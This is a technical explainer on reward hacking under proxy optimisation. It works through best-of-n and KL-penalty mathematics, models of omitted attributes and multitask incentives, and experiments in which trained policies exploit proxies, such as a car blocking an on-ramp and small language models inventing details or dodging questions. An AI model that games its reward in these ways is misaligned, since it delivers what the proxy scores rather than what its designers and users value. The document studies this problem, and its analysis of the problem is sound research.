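If the errors are independent of the true value and have tails lighter than every exponential, KL-penalised training works well. The best policy multiplies the base probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(U/β) (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*). Since the proxy U is the sum of the true value V and the error X, this factor splits into e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). The second part doesn't affect the distribution of V, because V and X are independent, so V is distributed exactly as if training had used the true reward with the same β. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V also has light tails and no upper limit, its expected value grows without limit as β goes to zero.

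The errors still use up some of the permitted divergence. If V is normal with variance 1 and X is normal with variance b, a divergence of d nats yields a true gain of √(2d/(1 + b)). An error variance of 3 therefore halves the true gain at any given divergence, compared with an error-free proxy, but more divergence never reduces the gain. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, so the researchers suspect that dependence between error and true value explains the falls in true value that others have measured.

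### Rewards with an upper limit

Strictly speaking, a reward on a finite set of outputs can't be heavy-tailed, because it has a maximum. This applies to any language model with a limit on the length of its text, since it has finitely many outputs. Kwa and colleagues consider a reward heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range.

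The theorems then work as approximations within that range. Pinsker's inequality implies that if the rewards span a range of B, raising the average by c takes at least 2(c/B)² nats of divergence. Raising it by 10 takes at least 0.02 nats when the range is 100, but the bound is only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats when the range is a million. An upper limit therefore rules out a huge gain at zero divergence, but gives little protection if it is far above the ordinary variation in true value.

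Designers can lower the limit by clipping the reward, replacing every value above some maximum with that maximum. This is harmless if the extreme rewards are all errors. But Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping can introduce its own errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

If the proxy's error has an upper limit, the strongest optimisation can reach a point where nearly all selected outputs have the largest possible error. Further selection can then raise the score only by raising the true value, so the true value may recover if some of the outputs with the largest error are good.

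### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n sampling makes this easy to calculate. The base policy produces n outputs, and the designer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. No training is involved, so n is a clean measure of optimisation pressure. The method can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy.

Its KL divergence has a simple formula. Rank the base policy's outputs by proxy score, and let r be an output's rank, running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random output has a uniform rank, while the best of n has density n·rⁿ⁻¹. The average of log r under this density is −1/n, so

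KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. If the base policy has two equally likely outputs, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact if every output is so rare that the n samples almost certainly contain no repeats.

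The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so best-of-n needs a great many samples to optimise hard. OpenAI reported that its reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats in tasks such as summarisation before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per answer to reach the same divergence.

Now suppose the true value is standard normal, and the proxy matches it except on one output in a thousand, chosen independently of true value, where the proxy is 100 points too high. The correlation between proxy and true value is then 0.30. The last column below is for normal errors with the same variance, and therefore the same correlation.

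| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy score | Average true value | With normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.52 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 11.8 | 2.27 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 64.6 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| 3,000 | 7.0 | 95.9 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 101.5 | 1.50 | 1.16 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 102.5 | 2.51 | 1.32 |

With 100 samples, there is a 90% chance that none has the error, in which case the designer gets the best of 100. With 3,000 samples, three are faulty on average, so the designer usually gets the best of about three. With 10,000, the choice is among about ten faulty samples. The true value peaks at 2.29 near n = 140, falls to a minimum of 0.88 near n = 2,600, and doesn't exceed 2.29 again until around n = 55,000.

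The error here is independent, and because it is bounded, it has the lightest kind of tail. The tail theorems correctly imply that the true value will eventually rise without limit, but not that it will drop by 1.4 before then. The error's density has separate peaks at 0 and 100, so its logarithm isn't concave.

The result also depends on the optimisation method. With the same proxy, the best policy under a KL penalty never loses true value as β falls, because the error is independent. But nearly all of its divergence comes from making the faulty outputs common, so its true value stays below 0.15 until the divergence reaches about 6.9 nats. Best-of-n has a higher true value than this even at its lowest point after the peak.

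### When there is a single peak

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) claim that for best-of-n and some similar methods, any bounded true reward follows one of four shapes: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, or steady decline. If it rises and then falls, designers could look for the peak and stop there. They say the shape depends only on whether true reward rises or falls with proxy rank at the very bottom of the ranking and at the very top.

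The example with the rare error contradicts this. The true value changes direction twice, even if we bound the normal distribution by cutting it off at some large value. The test predicts steady improvement instead, because true value rises with proxy rank at both ends of the ranking.

The mistake is in the proof's use of a theorem by Karlin. Under that theorem, averaging a function over a suitable family of distributions can't increase the number of times it changes sign. The theorem applies only if the function stays the same as the distributions change, but the function in the proof changes with n.

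A correct version needs the extra assumption that expected true reward has at most one peak as a function of proxy rank. For any constant c, expected true reward minus c then changes sign at most twice along the ranking, from negative to positive and back. By Karlin's theorem, the average true reward of best-of-n minus c also changes sign at most twice as n grows, in the same order. This holds for every c, so the average can't fall and then rise again. The assumption fails in the example, where true reward rises over the lowest 99.9% of the ranking, drops sharply where the faulty outputs begin, and rises again among them.

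Khalaf and colleagues tested a proxy that does meet the condition. They generated 60,000 summaries of one text with a small language model and scored them with a reward model. They made the true reward equal to the proxy except among the highest-scoring summaries, where it fell as the proxy rose. As n grew, the true reward of best-of-n rose and then fell, which the corrected theorem predicts. In a second experiment, they used a larger reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones to imitate its preferences. Some of the smaller models also produced a rise and fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy improved and then worsened as n grew.

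They also offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, that uses a sample of true rewards to find the n at which the average true reward stops changing. If the curve of average true reward against n has one peak, this is the best n. In the example, however, the curve is also flat near n = 2,600, where the average true reward is at its lowest after the peak, so a designer with such a sample would do better to estimate the whole curve.

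### Scores that already allow for error

The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate its output's true value. This is the regressional Goodhart effect, known as the winner's curse in auction theory and the optimiser's curse in decision analysis. It occurs even if the scores are unbiased, meaning that errors average zero at every true value. If true value and error are independent standard normals, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an average score of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77.

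This disappointment does not occur when the proxy is S = E[V | D], the expected true value V given all the information D that the selection uses. By the law of total expectation, the average true value of the chosen output then equals its average score under any selection rule that uses only D. Choosing the highest S therefore gives the highest expected true value that any such rule can achieve. Adding candidates cannot lower the average of the highest S, so it cannot lower the expected true value either.

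In the normal example, S is half of the original score. Halving every score removes the disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the designer makes the same choice. With the rare error of 100 points, the correction changes the choice. Almost every score above 50 comes from a faulty output, so S for those scores is the original score minus 100. The designer then gets the best of all n outputs, with an average true value of 2.5 for n = 100 and 3.9 for n = 10,000. With independent power-law errors and a true value between 0 and 1, the correction ranks moderately high scores above extreme ones.

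To compute S, the designer has to know how true values and errors are distributed, including in the tails, where there is least data. A designer who assumes normal errors when the real ones follow a power law will leave the extreme scores at the top of the ranking. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a particular choice may still turn out badly.

The proxy has to meet a stricter condition for training a policy than for choosing among outputs by score, because a policy can learn to produce particular kinds of output. Suppose two kinds of answer both score 5, and the base policy produces them equally often. One kind is worth 10 and the other is worth 0. The score is correct on average, so best-of-n with this base policy is safe if it uses the scores alone. But training could shift the policy entirely to the worthless kind without lowering the proxy reward. To rule this out, each output's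 score would have to equal its expected true value given its full content, not just the average true value of all outputs with that score.

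## What happens when the proxy leaves out something of value?

Theorems about tails treat the proxy's error as random noise, but many proxies err systematically by omitting something the designer values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a proxy that may be exactly right about everything it includes. Optimising it can still do harm, because the things it includes compete for resources with the things it omits.

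### Attributes that share a limit

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers called attributes, each measuring something the designer values. They make the following assumptions.

- True utility U is a continuous function of all the attributes, and more of any attribute raises it.
- A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Once the world reaches this limit, one attribute can grow only if another shrinks.
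- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The proxy is a continuous function of only some of the attributes, and it rises with each of those.
- The agent moves gradually through possible states, and its proxy utility eventually gets as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the agent settles in some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the agent could still raise the proxy by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included one. The paper notes that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal".

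Suppose a designer has one unit of resources to divide between x and y, so that x + y = 1, and the proxy rewards only x. The agent starts at x = 0.2 and moves resources from y to x until y has none. The table shows how four possible true utilities change along this path.

| x | ln x + ln y | √x + √y | x + y | x² + y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.83 | 1.34 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | −1.39 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.50 |
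| 0.8 | −1.83 | 1.34 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | −4.62 | 1.09 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 1 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With logarithms or square roots, true utility rises and then falls because each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the one before. While x is scarcer than y, the agent raises true utility by trading y for x. Beyond x = 0.5, y is scarcer, so the same trade lowers true utility. With x + y, the marginal values are constant and equal, so true utility doesn't change. With x² + y², the marginal values increase, so true utility falls first and then rises.

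The loss is unlimited only if utility has no lower limit as the attribute runs out. Diminishing marginal value is not enough, since both the logarithm and the square root make y extremely valuable at the margin when little of it is left. Losing all 0.8 units of y lowers utility by only 0.89 under the square root, but without limit under the logarithm.

Whether the agent ends below its starting point also depends on how much the designer cares about x. If the true utility is 3√x + √y, it rises from 2.24 to 3.16 at x = 0.9, then falls to 3, so optimisation still leaves the designer better off than at the start.

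This path is straight, and true utility falls along it once the y given up is worth more than the x gained. In a Markov decision process, by contrast, steepest ascent has to turn before the harm begins.

### When true utility falls without limit

The paper's main theorem shows that loss can be unlimited if, for every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and a true utility of at least u is compact when the attributes' minimums are ignored. Compact here means that the set doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction, so any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad.

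If the condition holds, then for any such proxy, any unmentioned attribute and any level u, optimisation leaves true utility at or below u, provided that the attribute's minimum is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, so does this guarantee. The condition fails for x + y, because y can fall without limit along the line x + y = 1 while utility stays the same. It holds for the logarithmic case, with ln x and ln y as the attributes, which can take any negative value.

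The final true utility depends heavily on the minimum. Suppose a regulation in the logarithmic example stops y from falling below some floor. With a floor of 0.3, true utility ends at −1.56, higher than where it started. With a floor of 0.2, it ends exactly where it started, and with a floor of 0.1, it ends at −2.41. It ends below −10 only if the floor is lower than about 0.000045.

The paper's theorem is weaker than the claim in its introduction that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves the designer "arbitrarily worse off". In any one world with fixed minimums, the loss is finite, because a continuous utility has a finite value at the final state. The loss becomes arbitrarily large only across a series of worlds with lower and lower minimums.

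The theorem also describes only the end of optimisation and doesn't establish how long the harm takes to arrive. Suppose the designer cares only slightly about y, so that true utility is ln x + 0.01 ln y. True utility then rises from −1.61 to a peak of −0.06 at x = 0.99. After that it falls without limit, but it drops below its starting value only when y is smaller than about 10⁻⁷⁰.

Compactness is awkward to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a sufficient condition in terms of what they call sensitivity:

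sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of the constraint used up. The set is compact if U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, every attribute uses up at least some fixed amount of the constraint per unit, and each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and tends to zero. Sensitivity can decline because each additional unit of the attribute adds less utility or uses up more of the constraint.

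In the paper's example, a system recommends content, and its designer values ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy is the sum of the first two. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the last two at 7, which gives a true utility of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from the last two to the first two, each further gain in the first two requires a larger loss in the last two. True utility therefore rises to 20 when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.1 when the first two reach 7.07 and the others reach zero.

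(The paper presents this example as meeting the conditions of its main theorem, but a sum of squares rises with an attribute only while that attribute is positive. Negative values would use up resources too, so the unmentioned attributes stop at zero however low their minimums are. The loss is real but limited.)

### Holding things still or changing the proxy

The paper proves that two remedies work under the further assumptions that U is concave, C is convex and both are smooth. One is to make the agent leave unmentioned attributes unchanged and set the proxy equal to true utility with those attributes at their current values. The proxy then equals true utility in every state the agent can reach, so any gain in one is a gain in the other.

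Holding the omitted attributes fixed is safe, but it can achieve little. In the budget example, holding y at 0.8 also holds x at 0.2. The agent can improve things only if there are spare resources or the proxy includes at least two attributes to trade against each other. The agent also has to know what to leave alone, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

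The other remedy is to update the proxy while the agent works. At regular intervals, the designer looks at the state of the world and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off. Without further assumptions, the best guarantee comes from switching the agent off immediately, because it might destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one. The paper therefore assumes an efficient agent, which changes attributes no more than its proxy gain requires.

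If a proxy limited to J attributes includes the J most sensitive ones and values them correctly, any small efficient step that raises the proxy also raises true utility, because resources move from less sensitive attributes to more sensitive ones. In the logarithmic budget example, x is the right attribute to reward until x = 0.5. A designer who checks each time x has grown by 0.1 will stop the agent there. A designer who checks after every 0.25 will see x = 0.45, let the agent continue, and find x = 0.7 at the next check, past the peak of true utility. The guarantee therefore requires a limit on how far the agent can move between checks.

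It also stops applying when the next most sensitive attribute ties with those in the proxy. Suppose four attributes have shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, true utility is the sum of their logarithms, and the proxy can include only two of them. The three scarce attributes tie, so whichever two the designer includes, the agent may take resources from the third.

Combining the remedies solves this. In each round, the designer mentions only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the rest fixed. The first round equalizes the plentiful attribute and one scarce one, giving 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The second gives 0.25, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.4, and the third gives 0.25 for each. True utility rises from −7.26 to −6.44, then −5.99, and finally −5.55, the highest possible value. The paper proves that this procedure converges to the best state in general.

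Both the updating remedy and the combined one require the designer to know how sensitive every attribute is at each check, including those left out of the proxy. They therefore help only a designer who knows every attribute that matters but can't put them all into one reward function.

### Paying for one task out of two

Economists had studied omitted quantities in contracts between people long before this. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the argument over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

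Holmstrom and Milgrom analyze the case of a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Under a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to work up to a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so they follow the homeowner's wishes. With any bonus for finishing on time, however small, the contractor loses pay by spending time on courtesy or detail, so they stop doing so. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without such care, so the bonus leaves the homeowner and contractor jointly worse off than a fixed wage does.

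That is harm compared with a real alternative, but it depends on the two tasks being perfect substitutes for the contractor's time. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in the same family of principal-agent models. The paper calls tasks substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost.

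Holmstrom and Milgrom work out how this changes the best bonus. If task 1 can be measured exactly, task 2 can't be measured at all and the agent does some of both, the best bonus per unit of task 1 is

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the marginal benefits of the tasks, C₁₂ is how fast effort on one raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of task 2 rises with effort on task 2 itself. Suppose B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal 1. If C₁₂ is 0.5, the tasks are substitutes and the best bonus is 0.5. If C₁₂ is −0.5, they are complements and the best bonus is 1.5, because paying for the measured task also encourages the unmeasured one.

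An agent may look after something its proxy omits if it helps produce what the proxy rewards. For example, if a machine's output is the time spent running it multiplied by the time spent maintaining it, an agent rewarded only for output divides its time equally between the two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out such complements by assuming that C rises with every attribute.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply the multitask model to the design of AI rewards. They suggest that designers may need to reward a driverless car for speed less strongly than they could, so that less reliable rewards for cooperative driving can have an effect. They argue that in some cases designers should not reward an easily measured outcome at all.

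### Distortion compared with the ideal

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build a theory of reward hacking on the multitask model. They start from five axioms that they think no alignment researcher could deny:

1. The quality of an agent's work has N dimensions, where N is at least 2.
2. The evaluation system reduces these to a smaller number of dimensions, K.
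3. The agent's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort.
5. When an agent has several tools, pairs of tools create new dimensions of quality, so N grows at least in proportion to the square of the number of tools.

They also assume that the agent behaves as if it maximises a weighted sum of qualities, with diminishing returns to effort on each dimension. Let wᵢ be the designer's weight on dimension i, let rᵢ be the evaluator's weight, and let λ, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly the evaluation drives the agent. The agent's weight is λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ on a measured dimension and only (1 − λ)wᵢ on an unmeasured one.

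Wang and Huang's Proposition 1 compares the agent's choice with the best possible allocation of the same total effort. The agent puts no more than the ideal effort into any unmeasured dimension, and strictly less if both allocations give every dimension some effort. Total quality is below the ideal. The proof is by contradiction. Because unmeasured dimensions have the lowest ratio of the agent's weight to the designer's, if one of them got at least its ideal effort, every other dimension would too, and the measured ones would get more than their ideal. Total effort would then exceed the budget. Wang and Huang describe the result as a specific instance of Holmstrom and Milgrom's finding.

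Proposition 1 proves distortion relative to the ideal, which is weaker than a fall below the starting point, and it doesn't imply that true return ever falls during training. In the budget example, let x be effort on a measured dimension and y effort on an unmeasured one, with quality √x + √y, equal weights of 1 and λ = 0.5. The agent chooses x = 0.8 and gets a quality of 1.34, compared with an ideal of 1.41 at x = 0.5. If training began at x = 0.5, it lowered quality from 1.41 to 1.34, but if it began at x = 0.1, it raised quality from 1.26 to 1.34. Proposition 1 holds in both cases because the model has no starting point.

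The proposition also does not follow from the axioms alone. A single score that equals the designer's true objective has K = 1, so it satisfies the second axiom, yet maximising it gives the ideal allocation. The proposition needs the extra assumption that some dimensions have no effect on the evaluation. The harm from a single overall score therefore depends on which score is used, although Wang and Huang argue that such a score makes matters worse because it compresses all the dimensions into one number.

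One proposal is to predict distortions before deployment with an index, Dᵢ, the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the designer's. According to the accompanying corollary, if all dimensions have the same returns to effort, the agent puts too much effort into a measured dimension when its index is above 1. This can fail because dimensions compete for effort, so an index is informative only in comparison with the others. Suppose three equally important dimensions have square-root returns, λ is 0.5, and the evaluator gives weights of 2 and 10 to the first two and ignores the third. The first has an index of 1.5, but the agent gives it only 7% of its effort, compared with an ideal of 33%, because nearly all of it goes to the second.

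Wang and Huang's result about tools has a similar gap. They prove that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. They conclude that distortion must eventually exceed that of any system with a fixed level of coverage. But Proposition 1 doesn't show that less coverage means more distortion. Suppose that every pair of tools interacts, the evaluator covers five dimensions per tool, all weights are 1, returns follow a square root and λ is 0.5. Going from 10 tools to 100 and then 1,000 reduces coverage from 91% to 10% and then 1%, but the loss of quality rises from 1.1% to 3.5% and then falls to 0.5%, because so few measured dimensions leave little for the evaluation to distort. If the evaluator instead put the same total weight as the designer on only the dimensions it covers, the loss at 1,000 tools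 would be about 80%. The conclusion therefore depends on how the evaluator's weights change as tools multiply, which the axioms don't specify.

### A partial test on small language models

Wang and Huang leave testing to future work. The closest thing to a test is *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), in which Wang, Du and colleagues trained language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters against learned proxy rewards and used the average of two larger reward models as a stand-in for true quality. They cite the equilibrium model as a theoretical counterpart to one of their measures.

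Neither proxy could check facts. The one built on a Qwen model favoured confident details, while the one built on a Llama model favoured displays of diligence. The researchers asked each trained model factual questions, as well as questions about studies, laws and companies that don't exist.

| Language model | Correct answers | No answer | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
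| Qwen before training on a proxy | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen with the Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen with the Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama before training on a proxy | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama with the Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama with the Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Correctness, which neither proxy measured, fell below its starting level in all four cases. With the Llama proxy, this was mostly because the models stopped answering and instead explained how to look things up, which that proxy rewarded. Neither proxy penalised models for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, but this tendency hardly changed in training. So an unmeasured dimension doesn't necessarily get worse if the proxy gives no extra reward for neglecting it.

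The effect on overall quality was milder. The stand-in for true quality rose and then levelled off, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak and well above its starting value. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which kept the models close to their starting point. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the drop was 0.067, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties. The overall scores also came from ordinary prompts, which rarely include questions with false premises, so they would not have reflected much of the invention found with the separate questions.

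The experiment supports the general prediction that training moves effort towards what the evaluator rewards. It doesn't test the theory's numerical predictions, because the researchers didn't estimate λ, calculate the index or vary the number of tools.

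## How accurate must a proxy be, and on which behaviour?

When a designer trains a reward model on people's ratings and tests it on more examples of the same kind, the average error measures its accuracy only on the kind of behaviour in the data. Optimisation changes behaviour, so a small average error does not show that the reward is safe to optimise.

### A small error in the wrong place

Suppose a company trains a customer-service chatbot whose answers are each worth between 0 and 1. In the data, one answer in 1,000 promises a refund that the company doesn't offer. This answer is worth 0, but customers like it, so the reward model gives it slightly more than 1. The reward model scores every other answer correctly, so its average error on the data is about 0.001. Yet the policy that maximises the reward model's score promises the refund every time and earns a true return of 0.

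A data distribution is safe, for a given average error ε and acceptable loss, if no reward function with an average error of ε or less can cause a larger loss when an agent fully optimises it. Otherwise, it is unsafe. The loss is the gap between the agent's true return and the best possible one.

If the data cover every action in every state, a small enough average error ε guarantees a small loss. Let m be the smallest probability that the data give to any action in any state. A mistake of size d on one action adds at least m·d to the average error, so no single mistake can exceed ε/m. Every return is then wrong by at most ε/m times the effective horizon, and the optimal policy under the learned reward loses at most twice that. The required accuracy can still be extreme. If the chatbot's rarest answer has a probability of one in a million, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires an average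 error below 0.00000005.

For any fixed error ε above zero, data are unsafe if they rarely cover some bad policy. Suppose a bad policy is deterministic, and the state-action pairs it uses have a total probability below ε in the data. A reward model can then score those pairs just above the maximum true reward and every other pair correctly. The bad policy is the best one under this model, but the model's average error is still within ε.

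Collecting different data may not help. If there are K worthless answers, at least one has a probability of 1/K or less in the data, so if the permitted error is above 1/K, the proxy can rate that answer highest. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are nonsense.

This argument shows that a reward model with a small average error can fail, but not how often learned reward models do. Training may leave the errors where they do no harm, but a designer can't tell whether it has from the average error.

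### Correlation under the base policy

*Correlated Proxies* uses correlation instead of average error. It requires only that the proxy and true rewards for single steps have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that a base policy visits. In its traffic simulator, for example, a few automated cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The true reward is higher when journeys are shorter, and the proxy is average speed, so the two are correlated in ordinary driving. The paper counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true return is below the base policy's, so a true return that peaks and then falls doesn't count as long as it stays above that level.

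When reinforcement learning maximises average speed, an automated car stops on the on-ramp and blocks the cars behind it, so traffic on the highway never has to slow down to let anyone in. Human drivers almost never do this, so the behaviour barely affects the correlation.

A reward model with a low average error correlates highly with the true reward. The paper proves that if the model's mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation r is at least 1 − ε. The same proof gives the stronger bound of √(1 − ε), so an error of 19% of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9.

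The paper's main theorem turns this correlation into a lower bound on true improvement. First, standardise both rewards by subtracting their averages under the base policy and dividing by their standard deviations there. Call the results Z for the true reward and Z̃ for the proxy. The proxy then splits into a part along the true reward and a remainder W:

Z̃ = r·Z + W

Under the base policy, W averages zero, is uncorrelated with Z and has variance 1 − r². Now average both sides under a new policy. Let P be the rise in the proxy and G the rise in the true reward, both in standard deviations, and let w be the new average of W. Then P = r·G + w, so

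G = (P − w) / r

The true gain is therefore uncertain only because w is. Since w is zero under the base policy, it equals the sum, over all states and actions, of W times the change in probability. Multiplying and dividing each term by the square root of the base probability, and then applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives w ≤ √(1 − r²) · √χ². Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, scaled so that each adds up to 1. The result is

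G ≥ [P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r

The bound always rises with r, even though it divides by r, so a worse proxy gives a weaker guarantee. This follows because P can never exceed √χ², by the same inequality.

### One answer in a thousand

Suppose r is 0.9 and training makes the chatbot always promise the refund, which it did with probability 0.001 under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence is 1/0.001 − 1 = 999, and √(0.19 × 999) is about 13.8, so the bound guarantees a true gain only if the refund answer scores more than 13.8 standard deviations above the average. The KL divergence for the same change is log 1,000, or only 6.9 nats, and reinforcement learning on language models often exceeds that.

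The table compares this bound with the lowest possible true gain, which follows from Liu and colleagues' formula for the worst reward with a given correlation. All figures are in standard deviations under the base policy.

| Proxy score of the refund answer | Bound on the true gain | Lowest possible true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −12.0 | −11.0 |
| 10 | −4.2 | −4.1 |
| 13.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
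| 31.6 (the maximum) | 19.8 | 28.4 |

So an answer can score 10 standard deviations above average on a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is 0.9, yet score 4 standard deviations below average on the true reward. The two formulas always cross zero at the same point, P = √((1 − r²) · χ²). The worst-case angle in the geometric projected-angle argument also reaches 90 degrees at this point, with r as the cosine.

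Few proxies reach such scores. If scores are normally distributed under the base policy, the best thousandth of answers averages only 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of r = 0.9, a policy that keeps the top 10% of answers is guaranteed to gain at least 0.5 standard deviations of true reward. Keeping the top 5% guarantees only 0.18, and keeping less than about the top 4% guarantees no gain. If the proxy and true reward are jointly normal, however, keeping the top 1% gains 2.4 standard deviations. The bound is pessimistic because it allows any error consistent with the correlation.

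Sometimes the bound doesn't guarantee a gain from any policy, even though a better one exists. *Correlated Proxies* proves that such cases exist for every correlation between 0 and 1. Its example for r = 0.5 has three outcomes, A, B and C, each with probability one third under the base policy. The agent can choose between A and B but has no control over C.

| Outcome | Proxy reward | True reward | Another true reward with the same correlation |
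|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Always choosing A instead of B raises the proxy by 0.41 standard deviations and the true reward by 0.82. The bound still allows a loss of up to 0.60, because a designer who knows only the correlation can't tell which true reward applies. If it were the one in the last column, which also has a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, the same change would lower the true reward by 0.41.

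### What the penalty should measure

The bound suggests training on the proxy return minus a penalty equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²) · √χ². The usual penalty in training language models compares action probabilities instead of occupancy measures, and uses KL divergence instead of chi-squared divergence.

The first difference matters when small changes in behaviour build up. Suppose an agent in a good state has a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad state, and the discount factor is 0.99. Doubling that chance changes the agent's action probabilities by a KL divergence of only 0.004 nats per step, but it cuts the share of discounted time spent in the good state from about a half to about a third. *Correlated Proxies* uses a similar environment to prove that no penalty in a very broad class of penalties on action probabilities can rule out reward hacking.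 For any correlation below 1, some environment contains a policy that scores better than the base policy on the penalised proxy but has a lower true return. The problem doesn't arise for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, because the two kinds of penalty are equivalent when there are no later steps.

The second difference matters for rare behaviour, for the same reason that KL penalties can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the refund answer has a probability of one in a billion under the base policy, all other answers have equal scores, and the penalty is 0.1 times the divergence. Under a KL penalty, the refund answer makes up half of the optimal policy's answers if the reward model overrates it by 2.1 points, which adds only about four billionths to the mean squared error. Under a chi-squared penalty of the same strength, the reward model would have to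 overrate it by about 100 million points. But if the reward model can't overrate any answer by more than 1 point, the same KL penalty prevents any answer with a probability below about one in 22,000 under the base policy from making up half of the output.

*Correlated Proxies* tested both changes in five environments. In the glucose environment, a policy chooses insulin doses for a simulated diabetic patient, and the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin over the patient's health. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political damage from lockdowns. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but gets extra proxy reward for standing under a sprinkler that makes all of them look watered. For the language model, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward. The table gives median true returns over five runs.

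| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

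Training on the proxy without a penalty produced a policy with lower true reward than the base policy in every environment. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures prevented this in all five. In traffic and glucose, it achieved more than 80% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic it achieved only 11%. Penalising differences in actions is a problem in the glucose environment because a policy can give only slightly less insulin at each step and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

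In the language model experiment, GPT-4o-mini preferred the answers of models trained with the chi-squared penalty over the base policy's 52% to 54% of the time in all five runs. With the KL penalty, the median was similar, at 51.5%, but one run ended at 12%.

These results use the best strength for each kind of penalty, which the researchers chose by looking at the true return. A designer usually can't do that, and the choice matters a great deal. In the traffic environment, a chi-squared penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave a true return of −54,350, almost as bad as with no penalty.

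### Coverage and the best of n

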